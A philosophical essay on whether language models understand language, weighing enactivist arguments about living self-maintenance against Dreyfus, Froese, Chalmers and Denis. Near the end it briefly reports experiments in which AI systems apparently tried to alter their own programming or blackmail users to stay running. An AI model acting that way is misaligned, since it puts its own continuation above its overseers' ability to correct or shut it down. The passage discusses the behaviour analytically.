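Enactivists think it matters a great deal that Otto is alive and the machine is not. In their view, a living being has to keep itself going, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Meaning begins with that difference, and language is something that such beings do together. Nothing is good or bad for a program that predicts text, so it doesn't understand what it writes, however fluent it is. If this is right, today's language models understand nothing they type in the imitation game, even if the interrogator takes them for human.

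### A bacterium in sugar water

Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, illustrates the first step with bacteria that swim by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn together, they form a propeller that drives the cell in one direction. When they turn out of step, the cell tumbles at random. As it moves, the cell detects whether the level of a nutrient such as sucrose is rising or falling.

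Suppose the cell meets sucrose levels of 10, 12, 15 and then 14. It keeps swimming while the level rises and starts to tumble when the level drops to 14. It may then set off in a worse direction, find a level of 11 and tumble again. Sooner or later it happens to point the right way. By repeating this, bacteria can travel a long way towards food without a map of where it is.

A chemist could describe all of this without calling anything good or bad. But Thompson points out that sucrose is food only because a cell has to take in matter and energy to keep rebuilding itself, and not because of anything in the sugar's molecular structure. The cell outlasts the molecules it consists of at any moment, but only by constantly replacing them, and it dies if it stops for good. The philosopher Hans Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", and enactivists call such an existence precarious. They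 hold that it makes events better or worse for the cell itself, without an observer having to judge them. Thompson summarizes the view as "living is sense-making in precarious conditions".

Self-production alone is not enough for sense-making. Chemists have made tiny bubbles that produce their own membrane and can repair a break in it. These bubbles either hold together or fall apart, and they can't do anything about worsening conditions. A bacterium, by contrast, can detect a falling level of sucrose and change course before it starves. Thompson, following Ezequiel Di Paolo, calls this ability adaptivity and considers it necessary for sense-making.

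A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when the battery runs low also seems to respond to worsening conditions. But if it never reaches the dock, it merely stops, and it can still be intact a year later. A language model is even less like a bacterium. Its parameters are a file that someone can copy, leave unused for ten years and run again unchanged. Some bacteria can also survive for years as spores with hardly any metabolism, and an enactivist presumably has to say that their sense-making stops during that time. But unlike a restarted model, a revived spore must feed again or die.

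This is a real difference between bacteria and language models, but it is harder to say that it makes things *matter* to the bacterium. Thompson says we can recognise an organism as a self with a world only because we are living beings ourselves. A critic may suspect a version of the ELIZA effect, in which people read concern into a swimming cell just as they read understanding into a program. The comparison is a little unfair, since the cell maintains itself and ELIZA did not, but maintaining oneself may not be the same as having concerns.

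Thompson accepts part of this. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* he distinguishes responding differently to what is good or bad from feeling it as good or bad. Sugar can be good for a bacterium without feeling good to it. So the enactive objection to language models can't simply be that they feel nothing, because the stakes that are supposed to give rise to meaning need not be felt.

If stakes don't have to be felt, a defender of language models may argue that models have them too. Engineers adjust a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors in predicting text, so, on this view, things can go better or worse for the model. Enactivists can answer that a model doesn't need a low error rate to go on existing. A bad model lasts as long as a good one until somebody deletes it. This answer identifies a real difference between bacteria and models, but it doesn't yet explain why a speaker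 would need a bacterium's kind of stakes to know what "Tuesday" means.

### From sugar to sentences

Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014), in *From participatory sense-making to language*, try to fill this gap. They adopt a definition on which a system is cognitive when its behaviour is governed by the norm of its "own continued existence and flourishing". They then treat language as one way that human beings, who are such systems, manage their lives together. They call it "languaging", a verb they take from the biologist Humberto Maturana, because they see it as an activity rather than a stock of words and rules.

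On their account, languaging regulates both the speaker and the interaction. Suppose two people are carrying a sofa through a doorway. One says "Left a bit", and the other asks "Your left or mine?" The first remark guides how they move the sofa, while the second addresses an ambiguity in the talk itself that could send them in opposite directions. Cuffari and colleagues think that people grow up with many practices like this, until language becomes part of how they perceive and act. The account builds on participatory sense-making, the idea that two people can create meanings neither could create alone.

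The sofa is an easy case because it is right there, but people also talk about dead relatives, next year's taxes and prime numbers. Cuffari and colleagues quote Stephen Cowley and Luarina Nash's objection that "neither language nor human problem solving reduce to biological sense-making". They reply that the objection assumes a split between lower, bodily abilities and higher, mental ones, which is a version of the old separation of body and mind. Someone remembering a dead aunt is still a living person in a particular place, drawing on a world full of language.

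That is true, but it doesn't explain how the thought comes to be about the aunt. Batisti and Vidal (2025), in *Post-Cognitivism and the Indissoluble Bonding of Languaging, Embodiment, and Thinking*, are sympathetic to this view of language, yet they describe a coherent enactive account of what words and sentences mean as "an unresolved task". Until enactivists can show how linguistic meaning grows out of a living being's needs, they will find it hard to show that it can't arise any other way.

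Birhane and McGann (2024) apply the idea of languaging to language models. They argue that claims about what the models can do depend on two mistaken assumptions: that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that he knows nobody who thinks language models are complete in either way. He has a point, since someone can credit a model with understanding without believing that it has captured the whole of English, which no English speaker has done either.

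Birhane and McGann therefore base their case on three features of human language that they say the models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness. People talk with their faces, hands and tone of voice as well as with words. They help to set the course of their conversations. They can also lose a friend or a job over a remark. Birhane and McGann illustrate this with "algospeak", the substitute words that people use on social media to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". People do this because they mind if their posts disappear, whereas a model can learn to use "unalive" correctly without having any posts to protect.

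The philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, makes a similar case in more general terms. He thinks that human beings always feel some discomfort, like a pebble in the shoe, and that thinking begins with it. When people talk, for example, they also argue about how to talk. They ask what someone means, or how anyone could say such a thing, and this changes the language. Computers, he says, "don't have concerns of their own" and only make moves in games that people invented.

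Noë also criticises Turing's typed channel. A digital computer needs inputs and outputs that someone can specify as definite symbols. Text meets this condition, but Noë says that speech, which he describes as "breathy, hot movement", does not. On this view, Turing's teleprinter removed the part of conversation that would have kept machines out altogether, rather than making the game fairer or harder. This argument was stronger before machines could speak. Systems like Griffin take in sound and video as streams of numbers and answer aloud. Noë could reply that this conversion loses what makes speech human, but telephones also turn speech into numbers, and people still converse over them.

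He goes further, saying that computers "don't even compute". If a calculator doesn't add, because only its user has any interest in the sum, then a language model doesn't think either. This conclusion follows from a general view about tools, so the model's fluency has no bearing on it.

### Dreyfus and common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an earlier critic who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that computers would lack common sense, a prediction that people could check. According to Dreyfus, Marvin Minsky believed that a few million facts about everyday objects would supply it. Dreyfus thought the difficulty lay in "knowing which facts were relevant in any given situation".

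Suppose a friend calls to say she is locked out in the rain. It is relevant that her neighbour has a spare key, but not that keys are made of metal or that rain fills reservoirs. A program that stores all these facts needs rules for picking out the relevant ones, then further rules for when to apply those rules, and so on. People don't seem to search through facts this way. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, thought that a person with a body, skills and concerns is already in a situation where some things stand out. The bacterium is a very simple version of this, since it doesn't have to look up whether sucrose is relevant.

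For decades the record of AI supported Dreyfus. But Durt, Froese and Fuchs, who share many of his sympathies, report in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that language models seem to know which facts are relevant in many situations, at least in a practical sense of "know". They were writing mainly about GPT-3, which is now very old. A current model will mention the neighbour when asked what the friend in the rain should do.

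Dreyfus's defenders can fairly claim that he was half right. He said that storing facts and rules would not produce common sense, and it did not. Neural networks did much better, and Dreyfus was enthusiastic about them for a time. But he also connected common sense with having a body and being involved in the world, and language models lack both. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) discusses the suggestion that training on text gives them much of the background that Dreyfus thought could come only from living a life. People have written a great deal about everyday situations such as being locked out.

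### Froese's dilemma

By late 2026, enactivists have to account for much more than common sense in AI systems. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators did no better than chance at telling GPT-5 from a person after fifteen minutes of conversation. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (Denis 2026) describes extended exchanges in which people use such systems to test hypotheses, raise objections and revise arguments. AI systems have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

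Embodied theorists who hold only that *some* thinking depends on the body can accept the mathematics in this record by treating it as an exception. The Philosopher's *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* notes that Plato and Descartes both took mathematics as the model of thinking that needs neither the senses nor the surroundings. Thompson can't make that exception, because his claim is about cognition in general. Finding a proof also raises Dreyfus's problem in a pure form, because a system has to identify the few steps that matter among countless others that are correct but nearly all useless.

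In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Tom Froese, who led the team version of the perceptual crossing experiment, poses a dilemma. Embodied and enactive theorists long thought that this kind of linguistic competence was impossible without the perspective of a living being. Language models now have it, so either they make sense of things without living bodies, or such competence never required sense-making. He directs this argument at a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Thompson, which maintains that no AI system comes close to realising relevance. Denying that the models are competent would avoid the dilemma, but their competence has become very hard to deny.

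An enactivist could say that competence never required sense-making, and Durt and colleagues offer the best explanation of how that could be true. They point out that people speak in patterns. A speaker often begins a sentence with only a vague idea of where it is going, and each word narrows down what can come next. Stock phrases and familiar ways of telling a story supply much of what people say, and Durt and colleagues compare the result to a collage. Writing preserves many of these patterns, and a model can find and recombine them without sharing any of the experiences behind them.

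For example, they gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, asking whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer reads like a real person's because many people felt that way and wrote about it. The reader then imagines someone who had those thoughts.

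This is convincing about the survey, where a typical answer is a good one, but less so about a proof that nobody had found before. Durt and colleagues can reply that old pieces may form a new collage. But the patterns would then have to include whatever it takes to choose the right pieces out of millions and check that they fit, and it is hard to see how reusing such patterns differs from reasoning.

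Froese also thinks that separating competence from sense-making creates a problem for enactivists, who say that human cognition is closely tied to lived experience. If a system with no experience can do so much of what people do, perhaps experience makes no difference to how well people do it.

People and machines could do the same things in different ways. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, even though birds have to flap theirs to stay in the air. Similarly, people may need living bodies to talk, even if machines don't. With this reply, enactivists can keep their claims about people. However, aeroplanes really fly, so the comparison suggests that the machines really think, in their own way.

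Durt and colleagues have a better way to resist that conclusion, which is to say that the competence is second-hand. On this view, language needs living beings to create it, and a model stores and reproduces what they created. Competent language could not exist without sense-making, but a system can produce a particular sentence without doing any. The weakness is again that models produce things that nobody had already created.

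Froese himself takes the other option and accepts that language models make sense of things. He calls them a new, non-biological form of sense-maker with a technological body. This is a considerable change, since he had earlier agreed with Durt and Fuchs that nobody should ascribe understanding to the models.

If a system whose parameters can sit unchanged on a disk for ten years makes sense of things, then sense-making does not require a precarious existence, which undermines the argument about the bacterium. Enactivists would then need another account of why anything matters to anyone. Froese presents this as an opportunity to find out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. That is a reasonable research programme, but it leaves open what a language model has at stake. Companies do withdraw models, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, but a model does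 nothing during a conversation to keep itself in existence.

Froese's choice also brings him close to Turing. He assumes that good conversation requires sense-making, observes good conversation, and concludes that sense-making is taking place. An enactivist who reasons this way can use the imitation game as a test of sense-making. But the conclusion depends on the theory, and the models' success is also a reason to doubt that theory.

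*Measuring the Machine* (2026) tries to avoid the choice by placing sense-making in the loop between user and model. It grants that the machine has no autonomy "in the biological sense" but says it takes part in making meaning, because its replies depend on its training, the prompt and what the user wants. This describes many exchanges well. Someone planning a funeral speech with a chatbot may end up with thoughts that neither would have produced alone. But in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory, both participants make sense of things. If only the user does, the chatbot is more like Otto's notebook than a partner. And if two language models work out a proof together, there may be no person in the loop to do the sense-making.

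### An alien, a brain in a vat and Stephen Hawking

Some people who are not enactivists question why intelligence would require a body. In the *Nature* commentary that declared current AI generally intelligent, Chen and colleagues called this demand a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

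Will Conner objected to this passage that no serious expert, as far as he knows, demands a *human* body, and that many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. Those who require a body usually do so because they think general intelligence involves adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. He also noticed that the passage shifts from intelligence to general intelligence. We might well call the alien intelligent, but the commentary's argument depends on its being generally intelligent. Conner added that Hawking was not at all like a brain in a vat, since Hawking had a body and aims of his own, with technology to help him pursue them.

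Conner is right about Hawking, who had also spent his first twenty years walking about and picking things up. The examples work better against the view that intelligence requires moving around *now*. If we would recognise the alien's intelligence from its messages, then something can show intelligence without moving around, and Turing was right that a text channel can be enough.

None of the three examples counts against the enactive claim, however, because all of them are alive or easy to imagine as alive. Hawking was alive, and a brain in a vat is living tissue. The vat would have to supply oxygen, remove waste and keep the temperature steady, so an enactivist can call it an unusual kind of body. The alien is the least clear case, because Chen and colleagues say only that it is disembodied, but most people would probably picture a creature that evolved and so wants something. If astronomers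 discovered that the alien's messages came from an automatic archive on a dead planet, people might be less sure what to say, though they could hardly deny that the archive gave good answers.

### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Chalmers, who co-wrote *The Extended Mind*, offers a more careful argument. He wants to refute the claim that language models can't think because thinking requires senses and they have none, but he does not claim that they do think.

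Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. The nearest historical example is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully grown, hanging in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that the man would still be aware that he existed. The man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so he is not quite a pure thinker. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system with no senses at all, which first judges that one and one are two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

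This seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something shows otherwise. He considers whether researchers might discover that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, as they discovered that water is H₂O. If so, the imagined system would be "schminking", his word for something very similar to thinking but not the same. He doubts the distinction would matter much, since the system's proofs would be just as good.

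Chalmers also considers the 4E claims. Each has a weak version, on which some thinking partly consists of processes involving the body, action or tools, and a strong version, on which all thinking does. He thinks the evidence favours the weak versions, which allow for pure thinkers. Even Barsalou, whose theory bases human concepts on perception, accepts that an AI system might have concepts of another kind.

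A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", and probably not "dancing". It could hardly think about a particular person such as Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it with him. But a being that could also exchange messages could pick up Obama's name from people who use it, as most of us did, and so think about the man himself. Chalmers reports that the senses seem to add little to a language model's test results. GPT-4 came in a text-only version and one that also handled images, and the two usually scored about the same on written exams.

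If Chalmers is right, lacking cameras and arms does not prevent a language model from thinking. This is a problem for Harnad and for the strong embodied claim, but much less of one for Thompson. Chalmers takes the strong enactive claim to be that all thinking partly consists of processes involving bodily movement, whereas Thompson's claim is about a being that keeps itself going. Chalmers says he does not address arguments that thought requires biology, and his description of a pure thinker leaves open whether anything matters to it.

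An enactivist may also doubt that we can really conceive of a pure thinker. Perhaps we imagine only a box that produces correct theorems, and assume it is thinking because a person who produced them would be. Language models now produce correct theorems, but this doesn't settle whether producing them is enough for thinking. The enactivist and Chalmers started with that question, and each finds a different answer obvious.

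### Talking with something that understands nothing

Denis argues that conversation does not require both participants to understand, and that it is more like multiplication than like weather. A computer that multiplies two numbers really does multiply them, and a chess program makes real moves. This argument answers the common claim that a chatbot only simulates conversation, in the way that a computer model of a storm simulates rain without getting anything wet.

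His reason is that conversation consists of operations in which one participant addresses another, who takes up what was said, perhaps disputes it, and so changes what they are talking about. If a researcher asks a chatbot for sources and gets a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist, the researcher can check it, complain and receive a revised answer. The reference was fake, but the request, objection and revision all took place. A book can also change a reader's mind, but its text doesn't change when the reader objects.

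Denis explicitly does not credit the machine with understanding, so he agrees with much of what enactivists say about language models and disagrees mainly about what counts as a conversation. The disagreement still matters. If only sense-makers can use language together, as Cuffari and colleagues imply, then the researcher was not having a conversation, and it is easier to believe that the researcher was having one.

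Denis also considers the objection that a chatbot isn't responsible for what it says. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that someone who asserts something commits to defending it. A chatbot can produce a defence, an apology or a promise, but it doesn't answer for them as a person would. Denis concludes that the conversation is real but lopsided, since each side affects what the other says next but only the person is responsible for what they say.

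This gives a more concrete meaning to the complaint that a model has nothing at stake. A doctor who gives careless advice may lose patients and a licence, and someone who keeps breaking promises will lose friends. But these stakes are social, and they don't obviously require a metabolism. People could set up a long-running AI system with a public record and a budget that shrank whenever its advice turned out badly. Enactivists would presumably answer that the system would not mind. That may be true, but the example of the bacterium was meant to show that a thing can have something at stake before it is able to mind.

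### Does the enactive view predict any failure?

A great merit of Dreyfus's argument was that machines could prove it wrong. Some more recent claims can be tested in the same way. Birhane and McGann say that language models lose track of conversations, rarely ask for clarification, and don't coin words or steer a conversation towards something they want. Noë adds that computers don't invent new games or new language.

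These are useful observations, but most of the failings could have causes other than the lack of a living body. Durt and colleagues note that models of GPT-3's time had trouble keeping to an argument or a consistent personality, and they already expected such failures to become harder to detect. A model may seldom ask what a user means because the people who rated its answers during training preferred an immediate reply. If engineers rewarded it for asking, it would ask more often without being any more alive. A persona prompt can likewise give it a goal, such as convincing an interrogator that it is human.

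The claim about new languages is harder to dismiss. A model will invent a word or a board game if asked, but Noë also means that people change their games and languages because the old ones no longer suit them. Schweizer's proposed test would come closer to checking this, because it requires a community of machines to develop a language and culture without human examples. If an enactivist predicted that every such community would fail unless its members had to sustain themselves, the test could prove the prediction wrong.

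A machine's behaviour when its own survival is in question might also show whether it has anything at stake. One reader at Daily Nous mentioned experiments in which AI systems had apparently tried to change their own programming or blackmail their users, and asked whether this showed that the systems had goals of their own. Another replied that the systems were only producing the sort of text they had learned to produce. Stories about people and robots who fight to stay alive are very common, so a model trained on human writing might well act out such a story with nothing at stake. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence of stakes.

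Enactivists could instead give up on predictions about behaviour and hold that only self-maintaining beings understand, however well other things perform. No conversation could then count against them, but they could no longer cite a model's mistakes as support, since a model that made none would understand just as little. They would have to rely on the undisputed fact that the machine does not produce or maintain itself. Whether that fact has anything to do with understanding a sentence is disputed, and to show that it does, enactivists still need the account of linguistic meaning that Batisti and Vidal found missing.
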